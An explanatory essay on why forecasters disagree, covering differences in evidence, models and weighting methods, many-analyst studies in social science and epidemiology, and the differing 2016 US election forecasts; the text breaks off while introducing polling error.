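# Why forecasters disagree: differences in evidence, in models and in methods of inference

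## Three levels at which forecasters can differ

Forecasting is estimating how something uncertain will turn out, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, who will win an election, or how fast an economy will grow. Many forecasters state their view as a probability, a number from 0 (the event will certainly not happen) to 1 (it certainly will).

People who have studied the same question closely can still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, an older exchange, three specialists estimated how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, meaning he thought it equally likely to happen before or after that point. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. They used this milestone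 as their working definition of transformative AI, a loose term for AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Other writers define the term differently.

Hundreds of hours of study evidently do not close such a gap by themselves. What could close it depends on its cause. One forecaster may know something that another does not. Two forecasters may know the same facts but disagree about how the thing they are forecasting works. Or they may agree on the facts and on what each rival theory predicts, but trust the theories to different degrees.

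### Evidence, models and methods of inference

Weather apps show all three differences at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why weather apps' forecasts are so varied* (2026) reports that on a Wednesday morning in April, the Weather Channel's app gave the temperature at Philadelphia's airport as 54 degrees and AccuWeather's gave it as 51, while the official reading was 53. AccuWeather also predicted that rain would start at the airport in 51 minutes, but the official gauge there was already collecting rain.

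Evidence, or data, means the observations that a forecaster has seen and accepts as sound. The apps share most of their evidence, because the US National Weather Service gives away its radar, satellite images and temperature readings. But AccuWeather adds readings from a network of 250,000 observers, so it has evidence that some competitors lack.

A model is an explicit or informal description of how something works, which forecasters use to turn evidence into a forecast. The government's free data includes output from 31 weather models, and the best forecast providers also use others.

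A method of inference is the rule, stated or tacit, by which a forecaster decides which models to trust and how much. The Weather Channel has a proprietary system that blends several models with the help of AI, and meteorologists at the better firms use their judgement to correct the output. People also use evidence, models and methods without a computer. Someone might see dark clouds in the west (evidence), believe that weather here comes from the west (a model), and trust that belief over a weather app (a method).

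A coin game separates the levels more clearly. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) imagine a researcher who flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should answer 0.25, and one who has learned that the first toss came up heads should answer 0.5. The two forecasters differ only in their evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops a theory of this case, in which all forecasters share one probability model but use different information. It adds that people with access to the same information may choose to use different parts of it. A forecaster's evidence therefore includes only the information he or she has actually taken in.

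Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads six times in ten, and has no information about the tosses, answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference from 0.25 comes from the model. A difference in method can arise only when forecasters consider at least two models. Suppose two people both wonder whether the coin is fair or loaded in this way. One gives the two possibilities equal weight and answers 0.305. The other is 90% sure that the coin is fair and answers 0.261.

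### The forecast as a weighted sum

Those last two answers are weighted averages, and so, at least roughly, is the forecast of anyone who entertains more than one model:

*forecast = sum over models of (model weight × what that model predicts from the evidence)*

A model weight is the share of belief that a forecaster gives to one of several models, and the weights add up to 1. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017), a survey of the technique, gives the full statistical version of the formula.

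The choice of model alone can change an estimate greatly. Steel describes how Durlauf and colleagues studied whether the death penalty deters murder, varying their assumptions about what drives homicide. Their estimates of lives saved per execution ranged from 20.9 to −63.6. Anyone who relies on a single model in this case will sound far more certain than the data warrant, which is Steel's main argument for averaging across models.

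Forecasters also need a way to set the weights. A Bayesian, who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem, starts from a prior, which is the probability a forecaster gives to a claim or a model before considering the evidence at hand. The Bayesian then multiplies each model's prior by the probability the model had assigned to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the coin in the game comes up heads twice, that outcome had a probability of 0.25 under the fair-coin model and 0.36 under the loaded-coin model, so equal priors become weights of 0.41 and 0.59.

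Bayes' theorem is one of several rules for weighting models. *ELISA* (2026), which presents software for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, describes an alternative called stacking. Stacking leaves out one observation at a time, checks how well each model predicts it from the rest, and picks the weights that make the blended predictions most accurate. The software provides the quantities needed for both rules. Two astronomers could therefore run the same models on the same spectrum, weight the models by different rules, and publish different forecasts without disagreeing about any fact or any model.

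### The swap test

The formula suggests a swap test for locating the source of a disagreement between two forecasters. We replace the evidence in one forecast with the other forecaster's, then the models, then the weights. The size of the change in the forecast after each swap shows how much that part contributes to the disagreement.

Suppose A and B are forecasting whether a technology will reach some milestone by a given date. Both use a trend model, in which progress continues as before, and a stall model, in which it runs into an obstacle. A has read a new report on the technology that B hasn't read. A's version of the trend model is also more optimistic than B's, and A trusts the trend model more than B does. A's forecast is 0.70.

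B's trend model gives a probability of 0.5. The stall model gives 0.1 for both people, with or without the report. B puts a weight of 0.2 on the trend model and 0.8 on the stall model.

| B's forecast, after each swap | Calculation | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.18 | |
| With the report | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And with A's trend model | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
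| And with A's weights | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

By this test, the report hardly matters. Sending it to B would close only two points of the 52-point gap, while the weights account for about 85% of it. The test shows where A and B differ, but not which of them is correct.

It also has a flaw, which is that the size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps. In the reverse order, giving B the weights first raises the forecast from 0.18 to 0.40. Giving B A's trend model, which yields 0.75 without the report, then raises the forecast to 0.5875, and adding the report last raises it to 0.70. The endpoints are the same, but the report now contributes 0.1125, more than five times as much as before, and the weights contribute 0.22, half as much as before.

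The reason is that the formula multiplies each model's forecast by its weight. News that bears on the trend model therefore matters much more to someone who gives that model a weight of 0.75 than to someone who gives it 0.2. So a claim such as "most of the gap comes from the weights" always depends on the order of swapping.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why this quarter's loss forecast differs from last quarter's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) proposes averaging the results over every possible order, which gives what is known as the Shapley value. For A and B, the averages over the six possible orders are about 0.06 for the report, 0.13 for the trend model and 0.33 for the weights, which add up to the full 0.52.

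The average hides differences between orders. If B takes over A's weights first, then the report, then the trend model, the model accounts for slightly more than the weights do (0.225 against 0.22). *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) raises a more serious concern about a related technique, which splits the gap in some outcome between two groups into an explained part and a remainder. The explained part can change sign depending on which group serves as the reference, and averaging the two values then hides how large each was. This problem doesn't arise for A and B, because every swap raises B's forecast in every order. In a real dispute it is safer to report the range over orders than a single share.

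The example also simplifies by holding the weights fixed when the report arrives, whereas a full Bayesian would update them. Suppose the report contains news that was twice as likely under the trend model as under the stall model. B's weights should then shift from 0.2 and 0.8 to one third and two thirds, and the forecast would rise to about 0.27 instead of 0.20. Evidence can change both what each model predicts and how much weight each model deserves, but the simple swap test measures only the first effect. If B declines to shift the weights after reading such a report, that choice is part of B's method.

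### Cotra's three types of disagreement

The test assumes that people can write down their models and weights, but they usually cannot do this on the questions that matter most to them. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) sorted such disagreements about when transformative AI will arrive into three types, by what one person could do to change another's mind.

In the simplest type of disagreement, one person knows more facts about a key parameter. For example, someone who has seriously studied computer hardware can tell a forecaster that progress will be faster than assumed, and the forecaster will often just adopt their estimate.

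Another type of argument concerns the model's structure. For example, a critic might point out that early AI systems will earn money that companies can reinvest in AI research, and that the forecaster only guessed at future spending instead of modeling this feedback loop. The forecaster may reasonably hesitate to add it, because two simplifications that err in opposite directions may offset each other, and fixing only one would then make the forecast worse. Still, Cotra thinks such arguments often succeed.

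The remaining type of disagreement comes from differing intuitions about how much weight to give various considerations when the parameters are debatable. Cotra calls this weighing "hard-to-access mental alchemy" and expects people to change their minds slowly. In her experience, most large and persistent disagreements on big questions about AI are of this type. She included her dispute with her questioner, who expected transformative AI around 2032, when the usual reference point was Cotra's median of 2050.

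That is one person's impression, from one family of questions. Cotra gave a reason for it in the same session, when someone asked whether her own worst mistakes came from missing facts or from bad reasoning. She said they came mostly from bad reasoning, because in AI forecasting new facts are hard to collect, hard to connect to the distant future, and likely to be obsolete within a year. She expected missing facts to matter more for people whose work is more concrete. So her claim should hold best for distant and unprecedented events, and there is no reason to assume it for elections or inflation. Differences in model structure can also produce very large gaps, as the death penalty estimates show.

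Cotra's types resemble evidence, model and method, but the boundaries are different. Her facts about a parameter combine an observation with the number it feeds into, whereas the three levels treat the hardware study as evidence and the resulting growth rate as part of the model. Her intuitive weighting covers both how much a person trusts rival hypotheses, which is method, and what value they choose for a number that nobody can measure, which is part of the model. Besides intuition, method includes explicit rules that anyone can inspect, such as the stacking that an astronomer might choose over Bayes' theorem.

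### Do the levels hold apart?

One objection to the scheme is that no evidence is free of models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, where we see the height of a column of mercury and need some theory to turn that into a temperature. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich lists seven ways in which models enter into data, including correcting for background noise, filling gaps, and merging records as different as tree rings and ships' logbooks. In *A Vast Machine*, a history of climate science, Edwards (2010) goes further and says that "without models, there are no data". Weather stations move, instruments change, and large parts of the planet went unmeasured for decades, so any global temperature record depends on many adjustments. The weather apps that disagreed by three degrees are a smaller example, since each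 had to estimate the temperature at that moment from readings that may have been minutes or hours old.

Disagreements about AI can also be hard to assign to a single level. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra described one camp that expects AI to leave economic growth near the 2% a year of the past century or so, and another that looks at the past 10,000 years and sees growth speeding up. Both camps know of the long record, but the first considers it too unreliable to use. This is a difference in evidence if evidence means what a person accepts as sound. But the first camp presumably rejects the record because of either a view of how historians reconstruct ancient output, which is a model, or a general rule of trusting only what somebody measured at the time, which is closer to a method.

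A Bayesian can argue that method is not a separate level. Once a forecaster has given each model a prior, Bayes' theorem determines how much weight each model should get in light of the evidence. On this view, if two people have the same evidence and models but still differ, they must have started with different priors. Some theorems give conditions under which honest reasoners with a common prior cannot keep disagreeing.

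This is a fair redescription, but it moves the problem to the choice of priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bayesians disagree about which priors a person may hold. Subjective Bayesians allow any that obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, most people grow more confident that the next one will be black, but some coherent priors make that confidence fall. Steel points out that Bayesian model weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, and that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

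Bayes' theorem also has a known weakness when every candidate model is wrong, as is normal outside simple settings such as coin tossing. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reviews results showing that the weights on the models then collapse too readily onto a single one, even when several predict about equally well. A new sample from the same source can shift the weight to a different model. A forecaster who knows this may prefer stacking. That preference is a judgement about which rule to use, and it can't be expressed as a prior over the models.

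A given difference can therefore sometimes be placed at either of two levels, but the distinction is still useful in practice. The parties to a dispute usually accept some things in common, and treating those as the evidence makes their other differences easier to see. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, for example, disagreed about what burning is. Priestley believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and he taught Lavoisier to test for it by mixing gases in a tube over water and noting how far the water moved. Lavoisier went on reporting the same water levels after he had decided that they measured oxygen. Since the two men already had the same evidence, they needed to argue about the model rather than take more readings.

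When the evidence itself is in doubt, forecasters can resolve the disagreement by auditing it. In the early days of nuclear physics, Hans Pettersson's assistants saw faint flashes on a screen when they bombarded silicon, and Ernest Rutherford's saw none. James Chadwick, from Rutherford's laboratory, visited Pettersson's and secretly alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions. This discredited the data, and both laboratories could accept the result without giving up any theory.

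*A Sketch of Good Communication*, an essay on how people should discuss questions like AI timelines, advises them to spend an hour or two explaining their models to each other before anyone tries to change a number. Two people may give the same date for human-level AI but hold such different models that they would recommend opposite policies, and the essay does not count this as agreement. If one person adds to their model a factor that only the other had considered, their new forecast may be more extreme than either original forecast, a result that averaging the two could not produce.

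The methods for resolving differences in weighting are weaker. Cotra suggests betting on nearer events, though people fear losing on a technicality while being right about the larger question. She also suggests carefully surveying a group the other person respects, and spending a lot of time face to face. Someone who mistakes a difference in weighting for a lack of information will keep sending reports to a person like B, whose forecast will rise only from 0.18 to 0.20.

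### Differences outside the three levels

If B adopts A's evidence, models and weights, B's forecast must be identical to A's. If real forecasters do this and still disagree, something other than these three causes the remaining difference.

Forecasters may be answering different questions. A reader of Wiblin's interview argued that this explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI futurists over "economic growth". Economists use the phrase to mean measured GDP, which counts market transactions, so an AI that makes videos almost free adds very little to it. Futurists often mean physical output. The reader suspected that most economists would readily accept that AI could raise energy use a thousandfold, for example by solving nuclear fusion, but would scoff at a thousandfold rise in GDP. Exchanging evidence doesn't help until both sides notice that they mean different things.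 The wording of a question can also shift answers even when its meaning is clear.

Another cause is noise, random variation in judgement that is unrelated to the outcome. A person turning a vague hunch into a number may say 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Thursday. Satopää and colleagues measured noise with data from a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and identifying the best performers had all made forecasters there more accurate. Each worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to correct biases. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of many people's forecasts also helps almost entirely by reducing noise. But detecting noise requires many forecasts of many events.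 With a single event, such as the arrival of transformative AI, it is almost impossible to separate noise from systematic error, and a gap of a few points between two people may mean nothing.

Finally, people do not always report what they believe. Forecasting tournaments guard against this with scoring rules such as the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Most forecasts are not scored this way, so other rewards influence what people report. *A Sketch of Good Communication* describes people who adopt an expert's number to look well informed without changing their own model. Such a person no longer disagrees in public, and the swap test cannot be applied because the number no longer comes from their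 model.

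## Many research teams, one dataset

Forecasters who disagree usually have different evidence as well as different models and methods, so nobody can tell how much they would still disagree if they had read the same things. Researchers who study how science works hold the evidence fixed by running many-analyst studies. They give many teams the same dataset and question, let each team analyse the data as it thinks best, and compare the answers. Because every team starts from the same evidence, the first step of the swap test is already done.

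### Red cards and immigration

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and showed how many red cards each player had received from every referee he had met in his career. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

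The project expressed the answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the darkest-skinned players face the same odds of a red card as the lightest-skinned, and a ratio of 1.3 means their odds are 30% higher. The 29 estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, roughly one that chance alone would rarely produce, and the other nine did not.

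The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were only weakly correlated with their estimates (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match), which suggests that the teams did not simply find what they expected to find. The teams with the strongest statistical credentials disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did.

A larger project tested a long-standing claim in social science, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey answers from 31 countries, along with immigration figures. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative (consistent with the claim), 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable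 from zero. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts in total. The teams rejected the claim in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to find out which decisions had caused the spread. They recorded 107 features of the analyses and the analysts, from the choice of survey question to the team's prior beliefs, but these left 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

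The two projects also show what happens when analysts see one another's work. Breznau's teams could revise their models after the organisers revealed everyone's results, but none chose to, although some had to correct coding mistakes. In the red-card project, the leaders rated on a five-point scale how likely the effect was, and their ratings moved much closer together after a group discussion (the standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 1.20 to 0.70). These findings are compatible, because a team can still prefer its own model while giving some weight to the other 28 when it decides what to believe.

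### A hundred published studies

Each of these projects examined a single question, and organisers may be drawn to questions that leave analysts many choices. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined 100 claims, each from a different study. They selected studies with usable data from a stratified random sample of papers that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields including economics, psychology, political science and criminology.

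At least five people reanalysed the data behind each claim. In total, 457 volunteers carried out 504 reanalyses, each working alone and choosing studies that suited their expertise. In their first task, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In their second, they had to produce one statistic that the organisers could compare with one in the original paper. The organisers never specified the statistical model, but they did specify details such as which cases to include when the paper contained several possible statistics for comparison.

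To compare the statistics, Aczel and colleagues converted them, where possible, into a single measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*. For two groups, *d* is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. The researchers had decided in advance to count two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05, which is three quarters of a point on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. They also tried a tolerance of 0.20, or three IQ points.

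| Measure of agreement with the original study | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Studies where every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
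| Studies where every effect size was within 0.05 | 5% |
| Studies where every effect size was within 0.20 | 23% |

The 34% for conclusions and the 34% for effect sizes match by coincidence. Both suggest less agreement than the 74% of individual reanalyses that agreed with the original conclusion. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, called the new conclusions "completely different" from the old ones, but later text in the release shows that this is wrong.

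Unanimity is a strict standard, since five reanalysts who each had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion would all agree with it in only about 22% of studies. All five actually agreed in 34%, so the disagreement must have been concentrated in some of the studies. When Aczel and colleagues required only a majority to support the original conclusion, 80% of the studies passed.

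The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. The original authors may have leaned towards large effects, or the reanalysts towards small ones. Some of the gap could also come from how the project chose its claims. Each claim rested on a statistically significant result, and choosing such results favours analyses whose estimates were high by chance.

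Expertise made no visible difference. Reanalysts who rated their statistical skill highly departed from the original results about as often as the others, although few people rated themselves low. Other researchers rated the quality of a subset of the reanalyses, and those rated highest matched the original conclusions slightly less often than those rated medium. This does not fit well with the idea that weak analysts caused the disagreement. Larger samples did not help either, since they reduce the error from observing only some people but don't determine how to analyse the answers.

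All reanalysts upheld the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments, but in less than a third of the observational studies, where researchers record what happens without intervening. This is probably because experimenters settle many questions when they design the study. For instance, if they assign people to groups at random, analysts have less need to adjust for differences between the groups. Aczel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they made these comparisons without formal statistical tests.

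The project may understate the disagreement, because the reanalysts could read the original paper and may have followed its approach. The organisers also dropped papers whose published result they had failed to reproduce using the original procedure. But the project could also overstate the disagreement, because some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new and some of the discrepancies may be mistakes. Each study had only five reanalysts, so a claim that held up might not have done so with fifty.

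### The choices that divide teams

These overall figures don't show which decisions matter, but an epidemiological project gives a clearer view because its organisers varied some decisions one at a time. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025) asked 16 groups of researchers whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke. The groups used a survey of older people in Europe and Israel to compare people who had never married with married people living with their partner. Their estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, where 1 means equal risk. Read literally, that is a range from 28% less risk for never-married people to 31% more.

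The groups disagreed first about whom to include. One dropped people who had married before the age of 18, who made up 3% of the survey's first wave, and another dropped everyone under 55, who made up 22%. Five groups removed people who married or separated during the survey, five ignored the change, and others used more complicated solutions. When one team changed only this choice, removing these people raised the estimate from 1.13 to 1.22 under one definition of the disease, but only from 1.10 to 1.12 under another.

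Two teams that start with the same dataset no longer accept the same evidence if they discard different records as unreliable. Differences in how teams prepare the data raise a similar problem. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a neuroimaging project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams processed the scans in the same way before testing.

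Analysts also choose which variables to control for. To control for age, for example, they compare people of the same age or use a statistical model to approximate that comparison. The 16 groups in the marriage project used 14 different sets of controls. Two groups controlled for nothing, and the longest list had 11 variables. Eight groups gave no reason for their choice, and one chose by gut feeling. Yet when Kowall and colleagues applied each set to the same people with the same model, the estimates stayed between 1.10 and 1.16.

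In the red-card project, the 29 teams used 21 different combinations of controls, and controlling for a player's league or club caused an argument. Ten teams had done so, and the leader of one team noticed that this might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. But the dataset listed only each player's club when the organisers obtained the data, and he could have received many of his red cards at other clubs. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without these variables and let them decide which version to keep.

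Finally, analysts have to choose a statistical model. In the red-card project, some teams used linear models, which fit a straight line. Others used logistic models, which estimate the chance that an event happens, or Poisson models, which estimate how often it happens. The median odds ratio was 1.21 for the linear models, 1.34 for the logistic ones and 1.36 for the Poisson ones. These differences are small compared with the full range of estimates, from 0.89 to 2.93. The two largest estimates came from a Poisson model and a rarely used alternative, and both had very wide margins of error.

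Five groups in the marriage project tried more than one type of model, and for four of them the estimate barely changed. The fifth group got 0.89 with one model and 1.18 with another, but the first analysis used about 123,000 observations and the second about 93,000, so the data changed along with the model.

### One wording, several questions

Most of the range from 0.72 to 1.31 came from a basic difference in study design, not from any of the choices that Kowall and colleagues tested in isolation. Ten groups followed people who were healthy at the start and recorded who fell ill later. The other six relied wholly or partly on snapshots, which recorded who had already had a heart attack or stroke at the time of the survey. With the same definitions, controls and model, a snapshot of the first wave gave 0.76 and the follow-up analysis gave 1.10.

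A snapshot and a follow-up study measure different things. A snapshot includes only people who are still alive, and earlier research had found that never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack or stroke. Many never-married men who had one are therefore missing from the survey, which makes those who remain look healthier. A snapshot also counts illness from before the survey began, while a follow-up study counts only new cases.

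An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. The organisers of the marriage project had one in mind, and they expected the word "incidence", which refers to new cases, to lead every team to a follow-up analysis, but some teams did a different kind. When the organisers separated the two kinds, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 1.31 for the follow-up studies and from 0.72 to 1.02 for the others. Some disagreement remained within each group, but the most striking disagreement, the apparent reversal of the effect, arose mostly because the teams were answering different questions.

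The red-card project has the same weakness. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, reviewed the emails its teams exchanged. One team understood the question as whether players receive more red cards solely because of their skin tone, so it wanted to compare players who were otherwise alike. Another wanted a plain description, for which "it does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards". Since defenders may commit more fouls, only the first team should control for a player's position on the field. The two teams can therefore get different numbers without disagreeing about the facts.

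In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell made a similar objection to the immigration project. Its teams had two main measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas as different as housing and pensions. Immigration could plausibly affect opinion in one area but not another, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke explained in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science rather than find the best possible test. In that situation, researchers have a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

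That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it means that the spread in such a project measures both how much room the question leaves for interpretation and how much analysts disagree once they have settled on a specific question. Engzell's objection is also weaker against the 2026 study, whose organisers narrowed the second task when the original paper offered several candidate statistics. Even so, only a third of the effect sizes fell within 0.05 of the original.

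When the question is clear and the data are simple, analysts can agree closely. Kummerfeld and Jones cite a project in which four teams of leading statisticians each analysed two small datasets. One of the questions was whether taking an allergy drug in pregnancy is associated with more birth defects. The teams used very different statistical approaches but reached similar conclusions. Kowall and colleagues mention a much larger example, in which all but three of 120 teams found a significant correlation between religiosity and well-being.

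Kummerfeld and Jones also think that expertise matters more than the original projects found. They sorted the red-card teams by how much confidence other participants had in their methods. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 among the teams with the top score and 0.51 among those with the lowest scores. This difference is suggestive, but one extreme estimate can greatly increase the standard deviation in a small group. Silberzahn and colleagues had used a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, and found no less spread among the teams that did well in one round of peer ratings.

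### How large the disagreement is

Most of the models in Breznau's project put the effect of immigration on support for social policy close to zero, although the project reported "massive variation" in its results and produced both significant positive and significant negative estimates. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the standardized estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Estimates in this range imply that a one-unit increase in immigration shifts support by less than 4% of a standard deviation in either direction. With tens of thousands of survey answers, even effects this small can be statistically significant.

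Mathur and colleagues then estimated how much of the spread was ordinary statistical error. After removing it, they put 90% of the underlying effects within ±0.014. This second figure is less secure, because methods for separating real differences from statistical error usually assume independent samples, and these teams all used the same survey. An unusual sample would have pushed many of their estimates in the same direction, so random error explains less of the difference between teams than the method assumes.

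This problem also affects the broadest comparison available. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, asked how much results vary when researchers change the population they study, the design of the study, or the analysis, while keeping the other two constant. For each source of variation, they calculated a heterogeneity factor:

*H = √((sampling variance + variance between true effects) / sampling variance)*

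Sampling variance comes from chance in who ends up in a sample. If *H* is 1, the results differ no more than expected from sampling variance alone. If *H* is 2, a researcher should double the margin of error to allow for the other populations, designs or analyses that someone might have used.

The median was 1.08 across 70 estimates for populations, 3.36 across 11 estimates for designs, and 4.08 across five estimates for analyses. So when different laboratories ran the same experiment on different groups of people, the results were usually similar, but changing the design or the analysis made a large difference. Such variation makes a single study less trustworthy. Holzmeister and colleagues calculated the effect for a field in which 30% of hypotheses are true and a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. If *H* is 1, a significant result makes the hypothesis 88.5% likely to be true.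 If *H* is 2, the probability that it holds in general, beyond that one design and analysis, is 49.2%.

The estimate for analyses is the weakest of the three. It rests on three papers. One of them, the red-card project, had a factor of 12.69, which falls to 2.72 without two teams whose margins of error were very different from the others'. Assuming that the samples are independent makes the factor too low, and vague questions make it too high. The factor is also relative to sampling error, so it can be high in a very large dataset even when the analysts' estimates are close together. These numbers therefore don't show that analysis matters more than design, although both probably matter more than the choice of population.

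### From estimating effects to forecasting events

Competent forecasters with no stake in the answer can therefore disagree even when they share the same evidence. The spread of results also supports Steel's warning against relying on a single model, because one team's margin of error does not account for the models other teams would have chosen.

The immigration project also provides some evidence of differences in method. The share of a team's tests that supported its verdict accounted for only about a third of the variation in verdicts. Breznau and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers interpret the same numbers differently, but Mathur and colleagues thought that the verdicts followed statistical significance closely. The teams were not asked how much weight they gave each model, so the project's data cannot settle the matter.

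Other findings apply less easily to forecasting, because the teams were estimating effects, not predicting events. People can disagree about an effect and still make almost the same forecast. Suppose a light-skinned player has a 0.4% chance of a red card in any one match. For an otherwise similar dark-skinned player, the lowest of the 29 odds ratios implies a chance of 0.36%, the median 0.52% and the highest 1.2%. On all three forecasts, he will almost certainly avoid a red card. Over 15,000 appearances by such players, however, the expected totals would be about 53, 79 and 174 red cards, so the disagreement would matter to someone forecasting the total for a league.

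A well-written forecasting question also removes much of the ambiguity that divided these teams. Forecasters asked "Will this candidate win the election?" have little room to estimate different things, but "When will AI transform the economy?" can be read in many ways, and people who answer it may be as far apart as the groups that took snapshots and the groups that followed people over time.

These projects also cannot show how much of a real dispute comes from models, because their organisers deliberately removed most differences in evidence, whereas forecasters usually choose what to read. And nobody knows the true effect of skin tone on red cards, so there is no way to score the 29 teams and give more weight to the most accurate, as there is with election forecasters soon after the vote.

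## The 2016 US election: the same polls, different models of error

On November 8, 2016, the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election, although every major forecaster had made Clinton the favourite. The forecasters had disagreed about how likely she was to win, and some had argued about it in public for days.

Americans choose their president state by state. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538. Trump won 306 while losing the national popular vote.

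### Four forecasts from largely the same polls

FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site, gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning in its last forecast, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. The Upshot, the data section of The New York Times (2016), gave her 85%. Natalie Jackson's model at HuffPost (2016) gave her 98.2%. The neuroscientist Sam Wang's forecast at his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, was the highest of the four, at 99%.

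Pollsters had published hundreds of state and national surveys, so these forecasters did not need private information. Wang (2016) explained in *The Presidential Meta-Analysis for 2016* that his program downloaded its state polls from HuffPost's database, so the two most confident forecasts used the same source.

The collections of polls did differ slightly. HuffPost left out polls made entirely by automated calls to landlines, and some of those came closest to the result. Silver told On the Media's *Nate Silver Won't Eat Crow* that these polls usually overstate Republican support, which happened to cancel the opposite error in other polls. Drew Linzer, who forecast the election for the website Daily Kos, checked whether a few bad pollsters had skewed his model's results. He reports in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that the results barely changed when he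 removed the two largest firms, which had supplied 29% of his polls.

Forecasters also agreed closely on what the polls implied. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) noted that on election day Silver and Wang both had Clinton about 3 points ahead nationally. Silver expected her to win 302 electoral votes and Wang 307.

Before the vote, the loudest complaint was about Silver's handling of the polls. FiveThirtyEight adjusted them for trends and for each pollster's record, and HuffPost reported that in Florida this turned a 1.6-point Clinton lead into a 0.3-point Trump lead. Ryan Grim, HuffPost's Washington bureau chief, called the trend adjustment "merely political punditry dressed up as sophisticated mathematical modeling" (quoted in The New Republic, 2016). Silver replied that the adjustments worked best empirically. The adjustments mattered in close states, but a difference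 of five electoral votes cannot explain why one forecaster gave Trump a 29% chance and another gave him 1%.

### How large polling errors can be

A simplified election shows how the same polls can produce different forecasts. Suppose the national vote decides the winner and Clinton leads the polls by 3 points. She loses only if they overstate her lead by more than 3 points. If polling errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, her chance of winning depends on the curve's standard deviation, the distance from zero within which about two thirds of errors fall.

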